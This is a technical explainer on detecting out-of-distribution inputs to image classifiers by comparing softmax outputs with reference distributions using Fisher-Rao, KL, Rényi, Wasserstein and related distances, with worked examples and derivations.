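# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by distances between softmax outputs

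## What an out-of-distribution detector reads from a classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained classifier comes from a different source than the training data. An input from the same source is in-distribution. Usually an OOD input shows none of the classes the classifier knows, such as a photograph of a car given to a model that sorts animals. Standard training assumes that test data will follow the same distribution as training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. OOD detection is needed because deployed systems can receive inputs that violate this assumption. In the related task of open-set recognition, the unfamiliar inputs typically belong to classes held out from the same dataset, whereas in OOD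 detection they usually come from another dataset.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had not formally defined "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and they gave a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies where the other has almost none. They count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, because the blur changes the image's appearance but not its class.

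Benchmarks also separate near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD data, which do not. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred other classes) as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, too many for a clean division by meaning, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on each. The datasets that detectors handled worse were labelled near-OOD, which partly explains low near-OOD results on ImageNet.

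### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw number per known class. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to z_C for C classes, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_C / T)]

The constant T is the temperature, which divides the logits before the exponential is applied. Ordinary classification uses T = 1, and a larger T makes the probabilities more even. For example, suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses produces the logits 5, 2 and 1. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. At T = 5, the logits are scaled to 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the probabilities become 0.500, 0.275 and 0.225.

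| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.047 | 0.275 |
| Horse | 1 | 0.017 | 0.225 |

The order of the classes is the same in both columns, so temperature does not change the predicted class. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities either, because the softmax keeps the differences between logits and drops their overall level. For example, logits of 15, 12 and 11 give exactly these probabilities.

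The probabilities always sum to 1, and there is no entry for "none of these". If a classifier for cats, dogs and horses is shown an aeroplane, it still divides all the probability among those three classes, and nothing in ordinary training pushes it to divide it roughly evenly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cat-dog classifier, which learns whatever features distinguish cats from dogs. If an aeroplane happens to have some of those features, the output can be a confident "cat" or "dog" even though the aeroplane looks like neither.

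The exponential in the softmax worsens the problem by turning a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its predicted class an average probability of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input far enough brings a ReLU network's top probability close to 1. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is an affine function (linear plus a constant) on each. As an input x is multiplied by an ever larger factor α, αx eventually stays inside one region, where every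 logit changes linearly with α. The logits have different slopes, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the top probability tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but it limits the methods that follow, because a detector that uses only the output cannot pick out such an input.

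### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes a numerical score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Some papers give high scores to in-distribution inputs and others to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs; here a high score means in-distribution. The developer can set the threshold without OOD data by choosing the value at which the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

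A small example shows how researchers grade a detector. Suppose that of 20 in-distribution images, fourteen score 0.99, five score 0.80 and one scores 0.50. Five OOD images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40.

The first measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input ranks as more normal than a random OOD input, and one can estimate it by counting pairs, with each tie counted as one half, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. The 20 in-distribution images and five OOD images form 100 pairs. Each in-distribution image at 0.99 ranks above all five OOD images, which makes 70 correct pairs. Each one at 0.80 ranks above three, which adds 15, and the one at 0.50 ranks above one. The AUROC is therefore 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

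The other measure fixes a threshold. Accepting every image that scores 0.80 or more admits 19 of the 20 in-distribution images, a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%. The same threshold rejects three of the five OOD images, so the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% TPR is 60%. Many papers instead report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted at that TPR, which equals 100% − TNR, or 40% here.

That conversion holds only when "positive" means in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues make OOD the positive class, so their false positive rate at 95% TPR is the share of normal inputs rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, the detector would have to reject everything up to 0.95, including six of the 20 normal images, or 30%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

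### The largest probability as a baseline

The simplest score is the largest entry of the softmax output, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is 0.936 in the worked example. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and nearly every later detector is compared with it. They showed that MSP is useful for ranking inputs, but did not claim that it accurately estimates the probability that a prediction is correct. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average MSP of 72% on photographs of scenery, none of which belonged to its ten classes, but in-distribution images usually scored higher. The AUROC for that pair of datasets was 95%. It was 91% for a CIFAR-100 classifier against the same scenery, and 85% for the digit classifier against typeface characters.

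MSP fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. If an OOD image and an ordinary image both have a top probability of 0.99, they get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. This failure is common. Li, Lu and colleagues tested MSP and three other scores, all computed from the logits or probabilities, on 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K. The threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

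Li, Lu and colleagues trace the errors to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. A spread-out output indicates doubt about which known label fits, not doubt about whether any label fits. Ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects produce spread-out outputs, and the scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, images of striped textures produced outputs as confident as those for normal images, and detection fell to about chance. Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misspecified, which is a strong conclusion given how well MSP does on some pairs of datasets. But the mechanism they describe is real and does not depend on taking the maximum.

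Rounding can also weaken softmax scores. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, very confident softmax outputs round to exactly 1, so many inputs tie. They used MSP to tell the correct predictions of a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, from its errors on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. An improvement over a 32-bit baseline may therefore come partly from avoiding rounding error.

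### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP for both OOD detection and misclassification detection, also known as failure prediction. Misclassification detection means finding the in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Both tasks are meant to avoid acting on a bad prediction, but a score that is good at one may not be good at the other.

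Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain why catching errors and detecting OOD inputs call for different rules. The best rule for catching errors accepts an input when the true probability of its most likely class is at least 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection. The best rule for OOD detection uses the input's density among in-distribution data divided by its density among OOD data. If two classes form overlapping bell curves on a line, errors cluster in the middle, where the top probability is low. OOD inputs may also fall there, but they may fall far out on either flank, where the top probability is high. MSP accepts inputs on the flanks, while a score that tracks density rejects them. The density score can therefore rank incorrect predictions from the middle above correct ones from the flanks.

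The measurements in the table support this. They are AUROCs, in percent, for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's hidden features lie from the class averages. The first two columns come from Zhu and colleagues. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) provides the last, which is an average over 77 sets of corrupted or otherwise altered ImageNet pictures.

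| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | Altered ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| Energy | 84.7 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| ODIN | 79.5 | 69.0 | – |
| Mahalanobis | – | – | 42.3 |

The Mahalanobis figure is below chance, so wrong predictions tended to look more normal than correct ones. The figure also depends heavily on the network, and on another one, ConvNeXt-B, Shin and Kim measured 80.7%, still below the 85.3% for MSP.

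Other comparisons had similar results. Jaeger and colleagues found that no method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures, and that OOD methods led only when the inputs came from entirely different domains. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker concluded that how well a method detects OOD inputs does not reliably predict how well it catches errors. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that MSP was not the best score for detecting OOD inputs but was the best of those tested for detecting misclassified ones.

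One response is to detect errors and OOD inputs with separate scores. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use MSP for errors and a second score for OOD inputs, each with its own threshold. The benefit was pronounced on far-OOD data but marginal on near-OOD data. Some of it is automatic, because their measure uses the best pair of thresholds, so the two scores together can never do worse than MSP alone.

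### From one probability to a distance

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the largest entry of the softmax output. Suppose the first two entries are the probabilities of cat and dog. The outputs (0.80, 0.20, 0.00) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) have the same MSP, but for pictures of cats the first may be typical, because cats resemble dogs, while the second may be unusual. Distance-based detectors instead measure the distance between the full softmax output and a reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution or the average output for a class. They flag an input when that distance is unusual for in-distribution data.

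How much this can add is an open question. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried one such score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (an expected log-ratio of two distributions) between the output and the uniform distribution, and reported in a footnote that its results were highly correlated with those of MSP. Also, when the top probability is 0.99, the other classes share only 0.01, and how much that remainder affects a distance depends on the distance's formula.

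Shin and Kim point out that MSP also loses information from the last hidden layer. In their ViT-B/16 network this layer holds 768 numbers, and around any given input, small changes along 767 of the 768 directions leave MSP the same to a first approximation. The same is true of any smooth single-number score, including a distance, although the one direction a distance responds to can differ from MSP's.

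Which distances a user can compute also depends on access to the model. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, a detector built on the Fisher-Rao distance (the length of the shortest path between two distributions), distinguish these levels:

- Black-box access: the user sees only the model's outputs, which some papers take to mean logits and others probabilities.
- Grey-box access: the user can also take gradients through the model, but still computes the score from its outputs.
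- White-box access: the user can read the activations of the hidden layers as well.

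## Mathematical analysis: distances between two class distributions

Let p be the softmax output and q the reference distribution. The choice of distance between p and q can change which of two inputs is farther from the reference. Take the classes cat, dog and horse again, and suppose the reference for pictures of cats is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). A classifier produces two outputs, A = (0.75, 0.24, 0.01) and B = (0.81, 0.09, 0.10). In A, 0.15 of the probability has moved from cat to dog. In B, only 0.09 has moved from cat, but it has moved to horse, which has a probability of just 0.01 in the reference.

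| Measure | Output A | Output B | Farther from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.150 | 0.090 | A |
| Fisher-Rao | 0.415 | 0.444 | B |
| KL, output first | 0.099 | 0.145 | B |
| KL, reference first | 0.076 | 0.072 | A |
| Chi-square, divided by the reference | 0.275 | 0.819 | B |
| Wasserstein, with cat and dog counted as similar | 0.075 | 0.090 | B |

MSP is 0.75 for A and 0.81 for B, so A is the more unusual output by MSP. Most of the disagreement between measures comes from how much weight each gives to a change in a small probability. In the formulas below, Σ is a sum over the C classes and ln is the natural logarithm.

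### Total variation

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two distributions. It equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it runs from 0 to 1. Some papers leave out the half, including *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012). The distance depends only on the absolute size of each change, so raising an entry from 0.01 to 0.10 counts the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.59, although the first is a tenfold increase and the second is an increase of less than a fifth.

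### Deriving the Fisher-Rao distance

The Fisher-Rao distance gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Its starting point is the Fisher information, which measures how easily data could tell two neighbouring distributions apart. Let each class probability p_k change by a tiny amount dp_k, with the changes summing to zero. The log-probability of class k then changes by dp_k / p_k. Squaring this change and averaging it over the classes, each weighted by its probability, gives the squared length of the step:

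ds² = Σ p_k (dp_k / p_k)² = Σ (dp_k)² / p_k

In geometry, a metric assigns a length to every small step. Adding up these lengths along a path gives the path's length, and the Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path from p to q. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* (Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Hotelling in 1930 and Rao in 1945.

Finding a shortest path usually means solving differential equations, because the cost of a step depends on where it starts. For class distributions, a substitution avoids this. Write each probability as

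p_k = z_k² / 4, so that z_k = 2√p_k

Then dp_k = z_k dz_k / 2, and each term of the sum simplifies:

(dp_k)² / p_k = (z_k² dz_k² / 4) / (z_k² / 4) = dz_k²

The squared length of a step is now Σ dz_k², the ordinary Euclidean formula, so the Fisher information matrix has become the identity. The probabilities sum to 1, so the z_k² sum to 4, and the point z lies on a sphere of radius 2. Since no z_k is negative, the simplex maps to only part of that sphere. With three classes, the flat triangle of distributions becomes one eighth of the sphere.

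The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the radius times the angle between the points. If z stands for p and z′ for q, the cosine of that angle is the sum of the products z_k z′_k divided by 4, which equals Σ √(p_k q_k). The distance is therefore

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(p_k q_k) )

The arc stays in the permitted part of the sphere because every point on it is a positive combination of its two ends. The sum inside the arccos is 1 when p = q, which gives a distance of 0. The sum is 0 when no class has positive probability under both p and q, which gives the maximum distance, π.

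Gomes and colleagues use this derivation for IGEOOD, drawing on Atkinson and Mitchell's *Rao's Distance Measure* (1981). They change variables because the Fisher information matrix is singular when computed directly from the logits. Under that matrix, adding the same constant to every logit is a step of length zero. The formula also holds at the edges of the simplex, where some p_k is zero and the original expression would divide by zero. Miyamoto and colleagues note that the map to the sphere extends the metric to those edges.

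The straight path from p to q, which blends the two linearly, is generally slightly longer than the shortest path. *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) proves that with three or more classes the straight path is at most π/(2√2) times as long as the shortest, or about 11% longer. With two classes the paths are the same.

Authors often justify the Fisher metric by a uniqueness theorem, which Le Brigant, in a tutorial for the software library Geomstats, credits to Cencov. Up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric (one that measures small steps by a quadratic formula, as above) that is unchanged when data are replaced by a summary that keeps all the information about the distribution. For example, splitting "cat" into "cat and heads" and "cat and tails" with a fair coin leaves every Fisher-Rao distance the same. Total variation and KL divergence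 also stay the same, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only Riemannian metrics. The theorem does not concern OOD inputs, so it is a weak argument for preferring this distance in a detector.

### The Hellinger distance gives the same ranking

The sum inside the arccos is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC = Σ √(p_k q_k), a measure of overlap. The Hellinger distance H uses the same sum:

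H² = 1 − BC = 1 − cos(d/2)

Definitions of H differ by a factor of √2, and the one used here ranges from 0 to 1. On the sphere, H is proportional to the straight chord between the two points, while the Fisher-Rao distance is the arc along the surface. Since a longer arc always has a longer chord, the two distances increase together. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026) describes BC, Hellinger and Fisher-Rao as equivalent up to a monotone transform. A detector that compares each output with one fixed reference therefore has the same AUROC whether it uses Hellinger or Fisher-Rao distance.

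The equivalence does not hold in training, which depends on gradients as well as order. In *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to keep their outputs stable when an attacker slightly alters the image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 51.5% with a Fisher-Rao penalty and 50.5% with a Hellinger penalty. The penalties also differ in scale, which may explain part of the gap.

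### Magnification near the corners

Dividing by p_k makes a step longer when it changes a small probability. For example, the steps from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.509, 0.491) and from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.999, 0.001) both shift 0.009 of the probability between two classes, but the second is longer.

| Measure | 0.50 to 0.509 | 0.99 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Fisher-Rao | 0.018 | 0.137 |
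| KL, starting point first | 0.00016 | 0.0141 |
| KL, end point first | 0.00016 | 0.0067 |

With two classes, the Fisher-Rao distance is 2 |arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √q₁|, where p₁ and q₁ are the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the first class. The same change in probability gives a larger distance near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. For example, the distance between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 is 7.6 times the distance between 0.5 and 0.509.

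This matters because a confident classifier puts most of its outputs near the corners of the simplex. With two classes, the outputs that give one class a probability between 0.99 and 1 span 1% of the range of total variation. Under Fisher-Rao they span a distance of 0.20, or about 6% of its range. This wider spread alone cannot improve detection, since stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the scores. The order can change when the outputs have several small entries to compare.

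Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes gives the same top class a probability of 0.99 on two inputs. For one input the remaining 0.01 goes to a single class, and for the other it is spread evenly over all 999. MSP is the same for both, and the total variation distance between the two outputs is about 0.01. The Fisher-Rao distance is 0.28, about 9% of its maximum. So the part of the output that MSP discards can noticeably affect a Fisher-Rao score, even when it holds only 1% of the probability.

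The distance also magnifies harmless variation. Two ordinary cat pictures with outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.999, 0.001) are as far apart as (0.50, 0.50) and (0.568, 0.432). This magnification helps if the small entries differ systematically between in-distribution and OOD inputs, but it makes normal inputs look unusual if those entries mostly reflect noise. It is impossible to tell from the geometry which is true.

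Fisher-Rao magnifies the corners relative to probabilities but compresses them relative to logits. Picot and colleagues show that with two classes the Fisher-Rao distance is at most half the change in the gap between the logits. The distance is close to that limit near the centre and far below it near a corner. The central move above changes the logit gap by 0.036 and has a distance of half that. The move near the corner changes the gap by 2.31 but has a distance of only 0.137. From (0.999, 0.001), even an infinite increase in the gap adds only 0.063. An input whose logits have grown enormously, like the scaled-up inputs in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, therefore has a very small Fisher-Rao distance to any other very confident input with the same predicted class.

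### Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions

The KL divergence of p from q is the average log-ratio of the two, weighted by the distribution written first:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence is zero only when p = q, and it has no upper limit. If the output comes first, the divergence is large when the classifier gives substantial probability to a class that has little probability in the reference, as output B does with horse. If the reference comes first, the divergence is large when the classifier gives little probability to a class that has substantial probability in the reference. The reference has only 0.01 on horse, so horse has little weight in the average, and output A becomes farther from the reference than B. The order is therefore part of the detector's design, and a description that mentions only "KL divergence" is incomplete.

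The difference matters more when the reference contains a zero. Because the softmax gives every class a positive probability, KL with the output first is then infinite for every input, so the score cannot rank them. The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a small number, but the score then depends on the number chosen. The table compares the output (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) with a reference of (0.80, 0.20, 0.00) and with two versions of that reference that move a little of dog's probability to horse.

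| Horse in the reference | KL, output first | Fisher-Rao |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.496 |
| 0.0001 | 0.622 | 0.669 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.688 |

The Fisher-Rao distance approaches a limit as the entry shrinks, while the KL divergence keeps growing. When the reference is the first argument, the KL divergence to the original reference is finite (0.139) because the horse term has zero weight.

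KL and Fisher-Rao are nevertheless related. Picot and colleagues give the inequality

1 − cos(d/2) ≤ ½ KL(p‖q)

They derive it from a known bound on the Hellinger distance, but a direct proof takes only a few lines. Rewrite the divergence with a square root, summing over the classes where p_k is positive:

KL(p‖q) = −2 Σ p_k ln √(q_k / p_k)

For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, so −ln x ≥ 1 − x. Putting x = √(q_k / p_k) into each term gives

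KL(p‖q) ≥ 2 Σ p_k (1 − √(q_k / p_k)) = 2 (1 − Σ √(p_k q_k)) = 2 (1 − cos(d/2))

Dividing by 2 completes the proof. If some q_k is zero while p_k is positive, KL is infinite and the inequality holds. The left side is symmetric in p and q, so the bound applies to both directions of KL.

A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small Fisher-Rao distance. The reverse is not true, since the table above has a pair with a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.688 and an infinite KL. For very close distributions, KL ≈ d²/2 in either direction, but the differences must be small relative to the smallest entries. The approximation is already poor for the move from 0.99 to 0.999, although less than 1% of the probability has shifted. In that case d²/2 is 0.0094, while the two KL values are 0.0141 and 0.0067. Confident classifiers operate in this region, so the approximation gives little reason to expect KL and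 Fisher-Rao distance to produce the same ranking.

### Rényi divergence and chi-square

Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order α, a positive number other than 1:

D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

The sum can also be written as Σ q_k (p_k / q_k)^α, which makes the role of α easier to see. A large α lets the class with the highest ratio p_k / q_k dominate, while a small α evens the ratios out. Several measures appear as special cases:

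- At α = ½, the divergence is −2 ln BC. It is symmetric and ranks outputs against one reference exactly as Fisher-Rao and Hellinger do.
- As α approaches 1, it becomes KL.
- At α = 2, it is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ (p_k − q_k)² / q_k is the chi-square divergence.
- As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio p_k / q_k.

*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022), a detector for text generators, uses the Rényi family because α adjusts the influence of the distributions' tails. In the opening example, α changes the ranking of A and B. With the output as the first argument, A is farther from the reference at α = 0.1, but B is farther at α = 0.2 and at all the higher orders listed above.

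The direction and the order are not separate choices when α lies between 0 and 1. Van Erven and Harremoës show that

D_α(p‖q) = α/(1 − α) · D_(1−α)(q‖p)

The factor in front is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. Putting the reference first at order 0.2 gives the same ranking as putting the output first at order 0.8. A search over both directions and all orders from 0 to 1 would therefore test every ranking twice.

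Chi-square divides by the reference probability, which makes it very sensitive to classes that the reference considers rare. Horse alone contributes 0.81 of output B's total of 0.819. Since D₂ increases with χ², the two rank inputs identically. Van Erven and Harremoës also put the measures in order of size:

2H² ≤ D_½ ≤ KL ≤ D₂ ≤ χ²

For output B, with the output as the first argument, these values are 0.049, 0.050, 0.145, 0.598 and 0.819. Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 TV², relates total variation to KL divergence.

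Such bounds are useful in proofs about convergence but give little information about ranking. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, for example, notes that total variation and Hellinger distance generate equivalent topologies. When one shrinks to zero, the other therefore does too, but the two distances still order A and B differently.

### Wasserstein distance and WOOD

None of the measures so far takes account of what the classes mean. Swapping the labels "dog" and "horse" in both distributions leaves every value the same. The Wasserstein distance can include similarity between classes. It treats probability as material to be transported and uses a matrix M, in which M_ij is the cost of moving one unit from class i to class j:

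W(p, q) = the smallest possible value of Σ P_ij M_ij

Here P_ij is the amount moved from i to j. The amounts leaving each class must add up to its probability under p, and the amounts arriving must add up to its probability under q. In the opening table, a move between cat and dog covers a distance of 0.5, and a move between any other two classes covers a distance of 1. Output A's Wasserstein distance is then 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, less than B's 0.09. If the distance between every two different classes is 1, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

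In *WOOD*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) built an OOD detector on this distance. Their score is the smallest Wasserstein distance from the softmax output to any one-hot prediction, and a high score indicates an OOD input. They tried two cost matrices. The binary matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. In the dynamic matrix, which depends on the softmax output, the cost of moving probability from class i to any class, including i itself, is 1 − p_i.

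Both choices lead to very simple scores. All the probability has to end up in one class, so there is only one possible transport plan and nothing to optimise. With the binary matrix, the cost of moving everything to class k is 1 − p_k. The smallest of these costs is 1 minus the largest probability, so the score is 1 − MSP and ranks inputs exactly as the baseline does. With the dynamic matrix, Wang and colleagues prove that the cost is

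Σ p_i (1 − p_i) = 1 − Σ p_i²

regardless of the target class. This score is highest for the uniform output. It uses all the probabilities, but neither matrix contains any information about which classes are alike, which is the main thing a Wasserstein distance could have added.

WOOD's strong results probably come from training on auxiliary OOD images, since its binary score ranks inputs in the same order as MSP. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the OOD data, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.9% for the binary matrix and 99.8% for the dynamic one, compared with 96.2% for ODIN and 93.4% for the Mahalanobis score. But they trained the classifier with a loss that rewards high scores on the auxiliary images, while ODIN and the Mahalanobis score are methods for classifiers without such training.

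The simple formulas are also faster to compute, because evaluating 1 − MSP or 1 − Σ p_i² takes a single pass over the C probabilities. Wang and colleagues instead used a general transport algorithm, whose running time they report to be on the order of C³ for the binary matrix and C² for the dynamic one. In their test with ten classes, it took an average of 0.0307 and 0.0035 seconds, respectively.

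### Which properties affect the ranking

The table assumes a softmax output with no exact zeros. KL, Rényi and chi-square have the output first, except where it says otherwise.

| Measure | Symmetric | Range | If the reference contains a zero | Work per reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Yes | 0 to 1 | Finite | C |
| Hellinger | Yes | 0 to 1 | Finite | C |
| Fisher-Rao | Yes | 0 to π | Finite | C |
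| KL | No | 0 to infinity | Infinite | C |
| KL, reference first | No | 0 to infinity | Finite | C |
| Rényi, α below 1 | Only at α = ½ | 0 to infinity | Finite | C |
| Rényi, α above 1 | No | 0 to infinity | Infinite | C |
| Chi-square | No | 0 to infinity | Infinite | C |
| Wasserstein | If the costs are | 0 to the largest cost | Finite | About C² with a fast approximation |

The table omits the most important property for a detector, which is how a measure weighs a change in a rare class against a change in a common one. This weighting reversed the order of A and B. The second most important property is how a measure treats zeros, because inputs can't be ranked if they all have an infinite score.

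Symmetry is mainly a convenience, because the output and the reference have different roles and a detector never needs to swap them. An asymmetric measure gives two scores to choose from. Fisher-Rao, Hellinger and total variation also satisfy the triangle inequality, which KL does not. So if a small change to the input moves the output by some distance, the output's distance from any reference changes by at most that amount. This bound is useful in proofs, but it does not make OOD inputs score differently from normal ones.

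Whether boundedness matters depends on how the detector combines its comparisons. It does not matter with one reference, because the unbounded −2 ln BC ranks inputs exactly as the bounded Fisher-Rao distance does. It also does not matter if the detector keeps only the distance to the nearest of several references, because each distance is an increasing function of the other, so both give the same nearest reference and the same ranking of inputs.

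Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances rank inputs the same way against a single reference, but they can rank them differently when summed over several references. Gomes and colleagues sum the Fisher-Rao distances from an output to all the class references. Suppose there are two references, and one input is at Fisher-Rao distances 0.2 and 2.9 from them while another is at 1.6 from both. The Fisher-Rao sums are 3.1 and 3.2, so the second input is farther away, but the sums of H² are 0.88 and 0.61, which makes the first input farther away. With an unbounded measure such as KL, one very large term can also outweigh all the others in the sum.

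Computing time is rarely a reason to choose one of these measures over another. Every measure except Wasserstein with a general cost matrix needs one pass over the C classes per reference, or about C² operations when there is one reference per class. For Fisher-Rao, the square roots of the references can be stored in advance, so comparing an output with all of them takes one matrix multiplication.

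Rounding deserves more care. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. If BC takes that value, the arccos formula gives a distance of about 0.0007, and anything closer is rounded to that value or to zero. Very confident outputs near a very confident reference can then tie, much as they do with MSP. An equivalent formula avoids most of the problem by working from the differences between the square roots:

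d = 4 arcsin( ½ √( Σ (√p_k − √q_k)² ) )

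## Mathematical analysis: the choice of reference distribution

The distance between the softmax output p and a reference q depends on both the formula and the choice of q. Detectors use four kinds of reference: the one-hot predictions at the corners of the simplex, the uniform distribution at its centre, class templates, and the stored outputs of individual in-distribution inputs. With one-hot references, most distances rank inputs exactly as MSP does, and with a uniform reference they become entropies. Templates and stored outputs can add information that MSP and entropy lack, because they record which classes usually share probability. Except where a source is named, these results are derived from the definitions and are not published findings.

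### One-hot references reproduce MSP

Let e_k be the one-hot distribution for class k, with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The Bhattacharyya coefficient of p and e_k has a single non-zero term, √p_k, so the Fisher-Rao distance between them is 2 arccos √p_k. If a detector keeps only the distance to the nearest corner, that corner belongs to the class with the largest probability:

min_k d(p, e_k) = 2 arccos √p_max

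Here p_max is the MSP. Since arccos is strictly decreasing, a higher MSP means a smaller distance, so the two scores have the same AUROC on any data. Other measures give the same result.

| Measure | Value for reference e_k | Value when p_k = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 − p_k | 0.200 |
| Fisher-Rao | 2 arccos √p_k | 0.927 |
| KL, reference first | −ln p_k | 0.223 |
| Rényi, reference first, any order | −ln p_k | 0.223 |
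| Chi-square, divided by the output | 1/p_k − 1 | 0.250 |

This is because a one-hot reference is zero for every class except k, so these measures depend only on the total probability outside class k, not on how it is divided among the other classes. In the earlier thousand-class example, the two outputs are 0.28 apart under Fisher-Rao, but both are 0.20 from the nearest corner.

Some distances to e_k depend on the other entries as well as on the MSP. The squared Euclidean distance, 1 − 2p_k + Σ p_j², is 0.32 for the output (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) and 0.24 for (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), although both have an MSP of 0.60. A Wasserstein distance with unequal costs also depends on the other entries. With cat and dog counted as similar, as before, the distance to an output that gives "cat" probability 1 is 0.10 from (0.80, 0.20, 0.00) and 0.20 from (0.80, 0.00, 0.20).

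The equivalence with MSP also requires both scores to use the same temperature. For example, the logits (10, 7, 0) and (10, 6, 6) give MSPs of 0.953 and 0.965 at T = 1, but 0.594 and 0.527 at T = 5, so the order reverses. If an experiment compares a distance at T = 5 with MSP at T = 1, the temperature may account for some or all of the difference.

### A uniform reference gives entropies

The uniform distribution u assigns 1/C to every class. Substituting it into the KL divergence gives

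KL(p‖u) = Σ p_k ln(C p_k) = ln C − H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the output is. The term ln C is the same for every input, so ranking by this divergence is ranking by entropy. The Rényi divergence works in the same way:

D_α(p‖u) = ln C − H_α(p), with H_α(p) = 1/(1 − α) · ln Σ p_k^α

H_α is the Rényi entropy of order α. Darrin and colleagues point out that a divergence from the uniform distribution is the output's negentropy, the amount by which its entropy falls below the maximum. They call the uniform reference ad hoc because it contains no information about normal outputs.

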